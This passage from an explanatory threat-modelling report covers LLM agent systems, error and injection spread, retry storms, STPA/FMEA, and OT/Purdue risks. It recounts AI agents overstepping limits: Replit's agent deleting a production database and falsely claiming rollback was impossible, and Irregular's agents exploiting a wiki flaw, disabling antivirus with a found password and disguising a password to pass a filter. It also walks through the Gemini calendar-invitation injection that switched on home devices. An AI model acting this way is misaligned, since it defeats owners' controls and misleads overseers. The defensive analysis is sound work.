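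Hub agents, which exchange messages with many others, break the assumption that agents are alike. Suppose each infected ordinary agent infects 0.6 other ordinary agents and 0.1 hubs, while each infected hub infects 6 ordinary agents and 0.2 hubs. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But 10 infected ordinary agents and one infected hub would cause

- 10 × 0.6 + 1 × 6 = 12 infections among ordinary agents;
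- 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 infections among hubs.

Both numbers have grown by 20%, so the outbreak has a growth factor of 1.2. If each hub infected only 3 ordinary agents, the factor would fall to about 0.98.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with two groups and a growth factor of 1.092. Isolating agents from outside systems and limiting what they can save reduce the factor to 0.381. Both values are illustrative rather than measured. The paper focuses mainly on a larger attack, in which hidden instructions spread widely and later trigger destruction. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to 5 August 2026, although researchers had demonstrated its separate parts.

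### Adding handovers to the threat model

The map of connections needs to show the origin of each piece of text that passes between AI components. The surrounding software should record the origin, because a model can lose or invent it when rewriting the text. A cautious rule is to give each output the least trusted origin in its prompt. Under this rule, most of the text from an agent that reads outside email will soon count as untrusted, so the analyst should focus on where such text can change records, send data or alter saved instructions. Agent-BOM can store these origins as attributes.

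At each handover, the analyst then compares what the sender and receiver can do. The comparison has to include both their tools and the person whose access rights they use. In the Now Assist case, it would look like this:

| Handover | True origin of the instruction | What the receiver sees | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket → categorising agent | Ordinary user | A ticket the administrator wants categorised | The administrator's right to read other tickets |
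| Categorising agent → record agent | Ordinary user | A task from an agent on the same team | The ability to change records |
| Record agent → attacker's ticket | Ordinary user | An update made with the administrator's rights | The confidential text |

Finally, the analyst looks for loops by following the arrows that carry text from one model's output to another model's input. If a chain of arrows leads back to its start, the text can circulate and reinfect a component that someone has already cleaned. An agent that reads its own saved notes forms a small loop.

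Some loops pass through systems outside the organisation. The booking company has only one agent, but a customer might use an assistant that reads the company's replies and answers them automatically. The analyst should therefore add a box for other people's assistants, with an arrow from the company's outgoing mail and another back to its support mailbox. Those assistants may also write to one another, so the analyst should draw an arrow from the box back to itself.

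## Malfunctions that spread without an attacker

An agent's mistakes can spread through the same connections as an attacker's instructions. An agent may take a wrong action on data that other systems share, or software may repeat a request until it overloads a system. Later agents may treat an earlier agent's error as fact. If many services depend on one model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once.

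### A wrong action on shared data

The booking company's assistant mistakenly leaves the condition "unpaid" out of its command, so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days. The database runs the command because it is valid and the login has permission to make the change.

Van hamme and colleagues trace the error's effects on the rest of the business. Customers with paid bookings receive cancellation notices, the payment worker tries to refund completed payments, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. The payment worker and the dashboard are working as designed, but with false records.

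Suppose the database holds 400 bookings older than 90 days, of which 30 are unpaid. The faulty command changes all 400 records instead of just the 30 unpaid ones, so 370 customers lose a booking they paid for. Restoring a backup corrects those records, but it can't recall notices or money already sent, and it erases genuine bookings made since the backup. The damage therefore depends on how quickly the other programs act on the change and how soon somebody notices the error.

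This harm occurs only if the model produces a wrong command and that command changes data. The booking assistant runs commands without confirmation, so Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the model's error rate becomes the limiting factor. An accident also becomes more likely the more the developer uses the assistant. If one update in 1,000 contained such an error and the assistant ran 50 updates a day, the company could expect an error about every 20 days.

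In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that the agent had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. The agent also generated a false statement that a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced a separation between development and production databases. The deletion is well documented because both Lemkin and Replit described it. Its cause is less certain, because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is model output and may not be accurate.

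### Loops and retries

Programs often repeat a failed request because many faults last only a moment. This becomes dangerous when several layers of software do it independently. Suppose an agent makes up to four attempts to call a payment tool. For each call, the tool makes up to four attempts to reach a billing service, which in turn makes up to four attempts to reach the payment provider. If the provider is down, one request from the agent's user can produce

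4 × 4 × 4 = 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 attempts.

With *L* layers and up to *a* attempts at each, the maximum is *a<sup>L</sup>*. A fourth layer would raise it to 256.

The average is much lower when the provider works some of the time. If each attempt fails independently with probability *f*, the average number of attempts is

(1 − *f*<sup>64</sup>) / (1 − *f*).

If a request can be tried up to 64 times, it takes an average of 2 attempts when half of attempts fail, about 10 when 90% fail, and 64 when all fail. Retries therefore add most of their load when the service is least able to handle it. A provider that normally receives 100 requests a second and can process 1,000 could face 6,400 attempts for each second of incoming requests. In what engineers call a retry storm, the backlog can bring the provider down again when it restarts, even though the original fault is gone.

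Agents make retries harder to contain. Ordinary retry code sends the same request again, so the receiving service can be designed to recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead reword the request or switch to another tool. If a refund succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent might issue a second refund that looks like a separate transaction.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop even when every service is working. Help Net Security recounts a case from Mandiant's report in which an accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. A daily spending alert would have come too late. Help Net Security doesn't name the company or give a cause for the loop. The case is a good reason to draw arrows in a threat model diagram from an agent to its cloud budget and to any service that shares its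 call limits.

### Errors that later agents accept as fact

When one agent's answer becomes another's input, the second agent may build on the first agent's mistake without checking it. Experiments on this produce very different numbers, partly because they introduce the error in different places and measure different outcomes.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and counted how many agents in its group adopted it. They tested six frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents per group. In five frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

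How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole group. When it started with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

The near-total spread probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would travel, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. In a separate test, they sent a plain false claim as a message. In most combinations of framework and task, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs, although in one it reached 47%. Presenting the claim as company policy raised the figure to 95% or more in most combinations. The test was of deliberate attacks, but it is relevant to accidents because models often state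 their own errors just as confidently.

Repetition can make an error more convincing. Let *β* be the probability that one message persuades an agent to adopt the error. If *n* agents repeat it and their messages act independently, the probability of adoption is

1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Xie and colleagues used a meaningless code word as the "error" and estimated *β*, the probability that an agent picks up the error from one other agent, at 0.37 for a fully connected group. When three agents repeat the error, the probability rises to 0.75. The three agents appear to be separate sources, but they all got the error from the same place.

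They also propose *β* × *ρ* > *δ* as an early warning sign that an error will grow. Here *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the error, and *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections can multiply something that passes through them repeatedly. This test fails for a one-way chain. A chain has no loops, so *ρ* is zero and the test predicts no growth, yet the code word reached about 92% of agents in their five-agent chain. An error can do harm without multiplying if it reaches the agent that takes the final action.

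Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how errors affect the final answers of a group of AI agents. They tested three Qwen models in six agent arrangements, using questions that required facts from several documents. An error in the agents' shared input reduced accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2–4 points for an error in a single agent's input.

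More accurate models were not necessarily more robust. The largest model started with the highest accuracy but lost 21–33 points when the error was in the shared input. Robustness also depended on how the agents were organised. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues, who counted agents that repeated or relied on a false statement. An error can spread through a group of agents without changing its final answer, especially if other agents still have the correct information. An error in shared input is more dangerous because it may leave no agent with a correct version to compare it with. This is a reason for a threat model to examine shared databases and documents before the messages between individual agents.

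The agent with the worst output is often not the one that caused the problem. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and then tried to identify the disabled agent. Picking the agent whose behaviour changed most was correct 43% of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77% and cut false alarms from 23% to 5%. They describe this result as exploratory.

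*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from tracking risk over several steps. In sequential systems, tracking risk this way improved error prediction by 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations. They found that groups of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated groups. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the logs, and do not show how often a group fails.

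The failure rates differ by much less than the amplification figure of 17.2. Single agents failed in 53.4% of tasks on average and groups of independent agents in 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as often. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so the 17.2 cannot measure errors passing from one to another. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, their amplification measure did not significantly predict performance. The figure is therefore unsuitable as a multiplier for an agent's error rate.

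### One model under many services

Agents that never communicate can still fail at the same time if they use the same model. A model that keeps answering but makes more mistakes is harder to detect than a complete outage, in which a booking assistant, for example, stops answering.

In September 2025, Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's responses over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. A customer who monitored only whether the service responded would not have detected the problem.

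A shared model also weakens checks between agents. Suppose one agent writes database commands and another reviews them, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they use the same model and misread the same requests, both can be wrong in the same 5% of cases, and the reviewer misses every error. Real pairs of agents probably fall between these extremes.

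Switching to another model supplier during an outage can create new problems, because the replacement model may interpret the same instructions differently and the new supplier may slow down if many other companies switch to it at once. The map of connections should therefore show each model supplier once, with arrows to every agent that depends on it, including agents inside products the company has bought.

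### Agents that go beyond their authority

An agent can also malfunction by pursuing its task too persistently. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, the AI security company Irregular set up servers and applications for a fictional business, MegaCorp. It gave AI agents three kinds of office work: researching an internal wiki, saving files to a backup server and writing social media posts.

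In the wiki test, a user asked for information from a restricted page. A lead agent passed the task to an analyst agent that had an ordinary user's login, internet access and the ability to run commands. The analyst reported that it did not have access. But the lead agent had instructions in its prompt not to accept refusals and to have its subordinates find creative ways around obstacles, so it kept demanding results. In some runs, the analyst exploited a flaw in the wiki, obtained administrator access and returned the restricted information.

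In the backup test, antivirus software blocked a download. In at least one run, the agent found an administrator's password in a local script and used it to turn the protection off. In the social media test, a filter blocked a post that contained a password, and in some runs the agents disguised the password to get it past the filter. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking or bypassing security.

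Only the wiki test was free of adversarial prompting, although Irregular's online summary says that all the tests were. In the backup test an attacker asks for malware, and in the social media test a malicious user demands the access details and falsely claims that management has approved the post. Irregular's full report contradicts the claim in Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* that the agents published passwords without being asked. The backup and social media tests are therefore not examples of harm without an attacker, but they are still relevant because the agents bypassed the controls without being told to.

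The results also don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Irregular does not name the models or give the number of runs. Its summary says agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", while the full report says they refused in most runs of the social media test.

Irregular also overstates MegaCorp's security when it says the company did everything right by conventional standards. The wiki's source code contained a secret key, and the backup agent could read a script containing an administrator's password. A conventional security review should have caught both. The prompts were also unusually forceful, although Irregular considers such language common. The results suggest that agents can break through weak controls when their instructions reward persistence and leave no acceptable way to report failure.

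### What hazard analysis adds

An analyst who draws an attack tree usually looks for ways someone could achieve a harmful goal. Safety engineers have methods that do not assume an attacker.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the components one by one and writes down how each could fail, what the failure would affect, and how anyone would notice. Part of a table for the booking company might look like this:

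| Component | Possible failure | Effects elsewhere | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Writes a valid but wrong update | False notices, refunds and revenue figures | The update changes far more records than expected |
| Assistant | Repeats a call without stopping | High bills; other services reach their call limits | Alerts on call rate and spending |
| Claude | Stops responding | Support emails go unanswered | Calls fail |
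| Claude | Makes more mistakes | Wrong replies and commands | Regular test questions, or customer complaints |
| Payment worker | Issues a refund twice | The company loses money | Comparison with the payment provider's records |

The last column is especially useful because an attack tree doesn't have to show how anyone would discover the problem. FMEA's main weakness is that it considers failures one at a time. It can miss accidents in which every component works as intended but the combination is unsafe.

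System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, is better suited to those cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, and it has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, including the feedback that each controller receives.
3. Identify control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances.
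4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen.

One loss for the booking company is that customers lose bookings they have paid for. The corresponding hazard is that a paid booking is marked as cancelled although neither the customer nor the developer decided to cancel it. The developer controls the assistant through instructions, and the assistant controls the booking records through database commands. The database returns the number of records changed to the assistant, which reports to the developer.

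STPA has four standard ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to a cancellation, they give:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | An unpaid booking keeps a place that another customer could use |
| Taken when it causes harm | The assistant cancels a booking that the customer has paid for |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant cancels bookings before the latest payments reach the database |
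| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A bulk cancellation stops halfway, leaving some records unchanged |

The second row is the unsafe action in the mistaken cancellation. It could happen in several ways:

- The assistant leaves out the "unpaid" condition, as in the published scenario.
- The assistant includes the condition but misunderstands how the database records payments.
- The developer asks for "old bookings" to be cancelled and forgets to say "unpaid".
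- The command is correct, but a customer's payment has not yet reached the database.

In the first three cases, the database may report 400 changed records, but neither the assistant nor the developer can tell from this count that something went wrong unless one of them knows to expect about 30.

Attacker-centred methods are most likely to miss the delayed payment. Van hamme and colleagues' tree for accidental damage requires the model to behave unexpectedly, but here the model does what the developer wants. Checking the command wouldn't reveal the problem either. The analyst has to consider whether the controller's information is up to date, which is a normal part of STPA.

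The analysis also helps to judge remedies. Van hamme and colleagues suggest a read-only database login, which would prevent the mistaken cancellation but also stop the assistant from cancelling the unpaid bookings. They also suggest holding the change until a person confirms it. That works only if the developer sees the right feedback, such as "400 bookings, of which 370 are paid". A developer who sees only the command could overlook the same missing condition. Confirmation would not catch the delayed payment, so the system would also need to check with the payment provider before cancelling.

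STPA has limits too. An assistant with a shell can take too many different actions to list one by one, so the analyst has to group them by effect, such as changing a booking, moving money or contacting a customer. The results also depend on which circumstances the analyst thinks of. A developer working alone could start with a short FMEA table and use STPA for the two or three actions that would do the most damage.

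### Accident or insider?

The mistaken cancellation is clearly an accident, because the assistant misuses a permission it was meant to have. Irregular's wiki agent is harder to classify because it deliberately worked around a restriction to complete its user's request, though it had no known hostile purpose.

Van hamme and colleagues use a NIST classification in which insiders count as adversaries. The analyst assesses adversaries by their capability, intent and choice of target, and accidents by their likelihood and range of effects. The wiki agent had an insider's access and considerable skill, so modelling it purely as an accident would leave out its ability to search for a way around a control.

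An agent's ability to retry can change the estimated risk considerably. Suppose three safeguards each independently stop 90% of harmful actions. A single error has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at each safeguard, it has a 65% chance of getting past each one and about a 28% chance of getting past all three. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but estimates based on a single error can still be far too low for a persistent agent.

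Such behaviour has also affected people outside simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. It found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how office assistants behave with their normal safeguards.

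Irregular recommends treating agents as potential threat actors. This is sensible when choosing safeguards but can mislead when looking for causes. A company can deter an employee with the threat of dismissal, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent. The cause may also be an instruction the developer wrote in the prompt, such as never to accept an error. Calling the agent an insider threat can draw attention away from the developer's choice.

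The best approach is to record the cause as a malfunction but assume the agent has an insider's capabilities from the moment it tries to get around a refusal. The analyst then includes every credential the agent could find and accounts for repeated attempts. At the booking company, a read-only login will stop a mistaken update, but not an assistant that responds to the refusal by finding the old production password in the settings file.

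## Paths into industrial and physical systems

An AI component can affect machinery as well as records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes through equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An analyst can map an OT system in the same way as the booking company's system, but must also include the physical process and how long it takes to go wrong.

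### The Purdue model

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which a consortium around Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The model divides the site into levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process up to the office network. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency, CISA, published with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

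| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Measurements for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian, a database of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
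| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported data |

Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, so an injected instruction usually has to pass through the lower levels before it can affect machinery. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which can shorten that path. An analyst needs both a Purdue diagram and a map of connections, because the diagram places such a controller at level 1, several levels away from the internet, while the map would show a direct link to it from the supplier's cloud.

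Plant engineers generally rank safety and continuous operation above confidentiality. A wrong command can injure people, and a sudden stop can cut off water or power, while a leaked temperature reading from a tank does little harm by itself. This changes some routine security decisions. Locking an account after several failed logins is sensible in an office, but it could shut out a control room operator during an emergency.

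Confidentiality still matters, because plant documents can help an attacker cause physical damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Sending such a command is easy, but knowing which valve positions will wreck a compressor takes refrigeration expertise. An office AI assistant that can search a plant's diagrams and operating procedures has access to some of that knowledge, so a leak at level 4 could be the first step of an attack on level 0.

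### A changed setpoint

A setpoint is the value that a controller tries to maintain, such as a tank level of 60%. An AI component may write a setpoint directly or recommend one for an operator to enter. The value could be wrong because of injected text, an ordinary model error, or drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. The controller then works correctly towards the wrong target. In STPA, giving the controller this wrong setpoint is an unsafe control action.

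Write access to a controller does not guarantee a physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents can turn access to a controller into lasting physical impact, lists three ways a valid write can fail. The write may be irrelevant to the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or it may be too little to sustain the condition the attacker wants. For each write link, the analyst should therefore record which value it changes and what could change that value back. Setpoints deserve particular attention because the control logic normally drives the process towards them.

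A study of home devices demonstrates the whole path from a stranger's text to a physical action. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations that had instructions in their titles. The attack worked as follows:

1. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The calendar agent returns the event titles to the orchestrator, the central model that plans tasks and launches other agents.
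3. The attacker's title tells the orchestrator to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator launches the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler, opens a window or switches on the lights.

Google had allowed only the orchestrator to launch agents and had kept each agent's context private. These restrictions failed because the calendar agent's output still entered the orchestrator's prompt. The delay also complicates an investigation, since the physical action follows a harmless message from the real user. If the log kept only that last message, investigators would suspect the user instead of the attacker.

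Nassi and colleagues tested the attacks on their own accounts and rated the risk as critical for the opened window and high for the boiler and lights. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, although their list shows ten out of 14, or 71%. The likelihood part of these ratings reflects how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it succeeds. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added defences, including more confirmations for sensitive actions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

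The study is only indirect evidence about industry, because a plant normally has trained operators and control logic between an office calendar and a valve, while a smart home may have neither. It does show that an analyst should follow text through every agent that handles it, up to the actuator.

### False data

An AI component can also cause harm without write access, if false data misleads it and an operator trusts its advice. Suppose a level sensor sticks at 50% while a tank fills. A model that reads the historian recommends keeping the inlet open. The operator checks the recommendation against a screen, which also shows 50%, and approves it. The check adds no protection because the model and the screen depend on the same sensor.

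Attackers already falsify what operators see, without needing an AI component in the plant. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* relays a CISA warning from April 2026 about attackers who manipulated data on operators' displays and interfered with controllers' project files, causing operational disruption and financial loss. Help Net Security's article on the food producer also describes fast16, sabotage software with components from 2005 that spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations without alerting the engineers. An AI component that summarises measurements or calculations adds another place where such errors can enter, and its summaries may state them confidently.

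The analyst should trace each AI recommendation back to the sensors it relies on, then look for a measurement that reaches the operator by another route. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and against what they can see, hear or feel at the machine. Direct observation works for a noisy pump, but less well for an unstaffed site many kilometres away.

### Loss of a business system

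A plant can stop even when its controllers are intact. Colonial Pipeline is a well-known example, although the reported attack path involved no AI. The company carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Criminals encrypted the company's business systems, and its chief executive believed they had got in through an old remote-access profile that should no longer have been in use.

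According to the timeline in chief executive Joseph Blount's written testimony, an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 on 7 May 2021, and a control-room supervisor ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. A month later, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the investigation had found no evidence that the attackers had tried to reach the physical systems.

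Blount said Colonial stopped the pipeline to help keep the malware out of the control network, if it had not already got in, although people often cite Colonial as a company that could not operate without its business software. The attack halted physical operations because the company was unsure about the connection between its business and control networks. A threat model should treat this separately from true dependence, in which a plant cannot continue because it has lost its orders, laboratory results or delivery records.

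An AI component can stop production if it fails or if an attacker takes it over. For example, an agent on a factory's business network might schedule production. If its model supplier has an outage, the lines may soon run out of approved work, but staff can prepare a schedule by hand. If an attacker takes over the agent, managers may stop the lines because they cannot tell whether it sent anything to the controllers. A manual schedule would not resolve that uncertainty. Managers would need a connection that the agent could not use to send commands, and records confirming that it had sent none.

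Restarting can take longer than stopping. *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* (Luczak) reports that the US pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of $986,400. The regulator alleged that Colonial had not prepared adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this contributed to the national impact. A more recent survey suggests that the weakness is common. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure is third-hand and depends on who responded, but a team can test its own plant by running it manually.

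### Attackers who use AI and AI that fails

Reports of "AI attacks" on industry in 2026 mostly concern attackers who used AI as a tool. The target may have had no AI component, so these reports provide little evidence about the danger of installing one.

The best-documented case is an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, investigated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attackers used Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and GPT models to analyse what they collected. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a gateway connected to the utility's operational systems as a promising target without being asked to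 look for one. The attempt to get through the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that operational systems were compromised.

In August, US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens controllers. The attackers were using internet scanning services to find poorly protected controllers, and the recommended defence was to take them off the internet. The advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*, describes "AI-assisted development" of attack scripts, not the new class of weapon that the headline suggests. CISA likewise concluded in its alert of 30 November, reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, that attackers' AI frameworks add speed and scale but do not change their techniques.

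A laboratory test suggests that AI models could speed up attacks on industrial systems. The consultancy Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant and gave AI models only the address ranges of its networks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight attack objectives, including moving a robotic arm. In the one run with a reported time, a model took just over 16 minutes to get through the outer defences and start operating in the control zone. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. One gateway had open, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, so anyone who took it over could reach all of them. The results do not predict success rates in real plants, because the test rules required human approval before any physical action and Booz Allen, which designed the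 test, sells security services.

Cyberattacks caused physical damage in 2026. The same article reports that attacks on utilities in at least seven US states led to lost water pressure and flooding, and that a British gas-turbine plant was offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

None of these accounts describes a failure of an AI component inside a plant. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because operators may have no duty to publish them. If a person accepts a bad recommendation from the AI component, the incident report may also record operator error.

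Attackers who use AI find and follow existing paths faster, so an analyst updating a threat model should shorten the assumed time for each step and revisit paths that once seemed too laborious. An AI component inside the plant adds new paths, which the analyst has to include even if no attacker is interested in the site.

### Official guidance

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary, though firmly worded in places. It advises operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity.

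CISA recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system, preferably through one-way transfers and a staging area with audit records, so that the AI system has no standing access to the control network. This works for a model that forecasts maintenance, but not for one that adjusts the process, because that model needs a route back into the network.

The guidance on human decisions is clearest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It says that people remain responsible for safety and that operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does update control logic, operators should add points where a person can step in, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. Logs should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, which would help with the authority problem described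 for the booking company's database.

Operators are advised to make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should set minimum performance levels, switch the AI off if it falls below them, and include bypassing or replacing it in their incident plans. Staff also have to keep practising the manual skills that automation can erode.

Testing should begin on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real controllers connected to a simulated process. Operators should test in production only after that. They should check for delays and incompatibilities as well as wrong answers, because a correct command that arrives late can still be unsafe.

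According to the guidance, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as practices mature. Anomaly detection may find subtle faults earlier, but it can drift or misclassify data like any other model, so it should supplement a fixed physical limit, not replace it.

Several newer documents cover related subjects. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting agents. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, summarises the guidance as deploying agents incrementally, with rigorous monitoring and human oversight. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, describes April guidance on dividing OT into zones with controlled connections, while allowing for old equipment and safety requirements. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports a later NSA document,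 aimed mainly at national security systems, that warns of new attack surfaces when organisations add AI to OT. It also lists the December guidance among related federal efforts, so operators should read them together.

### When an alarm comes too late

According to the guidance, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The time a person has to intervene depends on the process, and the analyst can often estimate it with simple arithmetic.

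In a constructed example, an AI component sends a wrong setpoint to a tank that is 40% full. The inlet opens and the level rises by 5 percentage points a minute. An alarm sounds at 60%, and an operator needs 10 minutes to notice it, find the cause and close the inlet. At 85%, a separate automatic device, called a trip, closes the inlet.

| Time | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 40% | The wrong setpoint takes effect |
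| 4 minutes | 60% | The alarm sounds |
| 9 minutes | 85% | The independent trip closes the inlet |
| 12 minutes | 100% | The tank overflows if the trip has not acted |
| 14 minutes | – | The operator would have finished responding |

An alarm prevents the overflow only if

time until the alarm + response time < time until the overflow.

The alarm sounds at 4 minutes and the operator takes another 10 to respond, which is two minutes too late to prevent the overflow. The operator would have to respond in less than 8 minutes, or the alarm would have to sound within the first 2 minutes, before the level reached 50%. If the tank often reaches 50% in normal use, that earlier alarm would produce many false warnings, and operators might start to ignore it. The trip prevents the overflow if the inlet finishes closing within the remaining 3 minutes.

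The difference grows if the process speeds up. If the level rises twice as fast, the alarm sounds after 2 minutes and the tank overflows after 6, but the operator still needs 10 minutes after the alarm and finishes 6 minutes too late. The trip responds to the level, so it now acts earlier, after 4.5 minutes. That leaves only 1.5 minutes for the inlet to close, so the analyst also has to check how fast the valve closes.

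The safeguard therefore has to be close to the equipment, where it can act without a person or a network to stop the AI component from causing physical harm. The trip needs its own sensor, because it will not act if it shares a stuck sensor with the model. It also needs its own logic and its own means of closing the inlet. Nothing at the higher levels should be able to change the trip, because if the AI component's account can alter its threshold, a single compromise can defeat both.

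Human approval is more useful before the setpoint changes, when the tank has not started to fill and the operator can take 10 minutes or an hour to decide. Approval still depends on accurate information, so it cannot replace the trip.

A trip protects the tank by interrupting production. An AI component that keeps sending bad setpoints could trigger the trip repeatedly, stopping the plant each time without causing a spill. Some processes, such as cooling, are dangerous to stop. The analyst should therefore draw an arrow from the trip to everything that depends on the flow it cuts off.

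## Scoring the paths

A threat model usually contains more paths than a team can block at once, so the team must decide which to deal with first. The team can rate each path on a coarse scale, such as low, moderate and high, or calculate a score from the properties of each step. The booking company's paths have coarse ratings, while those for the healthcare assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi studied have calculated scores. In both cases, the rules used to rate or score the paths can change their order of priority.

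### MATRA's rules

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues applied to the booking company, combines likelihood with impact. The analyst starts at the bottom of an attack tree with a specific route, such as a hidden instruction in a support email. The analyst then rates the route's capability fit, which is how well the attacker's skill matches what the route requires, and its residual success, which is how likely the route is to work despite existing controls.

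Capability fit comes from this table:

| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The analyst then looks up the route's likelihood:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
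|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each harm in the booking company's trees requires two objectives, such as manipulating the model and getting data out. Within an objective, the analyst takes the most likely route, because an attacker will choose the easiest. Across objectives, the analyst takes the least likely, because all of them have to succeed. If *L<sub>ij</sub>* is the likelihood of route *i* to objective *j*, then

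likelihood of the harm = min<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *L<sub>ij</sub>*.

The business rates the impact separately. A low impact is limited and easy to recover from. A moderate impact takes effort and extra resources to repair. A high impact causes major disruption or losses, and recovery is long or impossible. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk is likelihood × impact, from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high).

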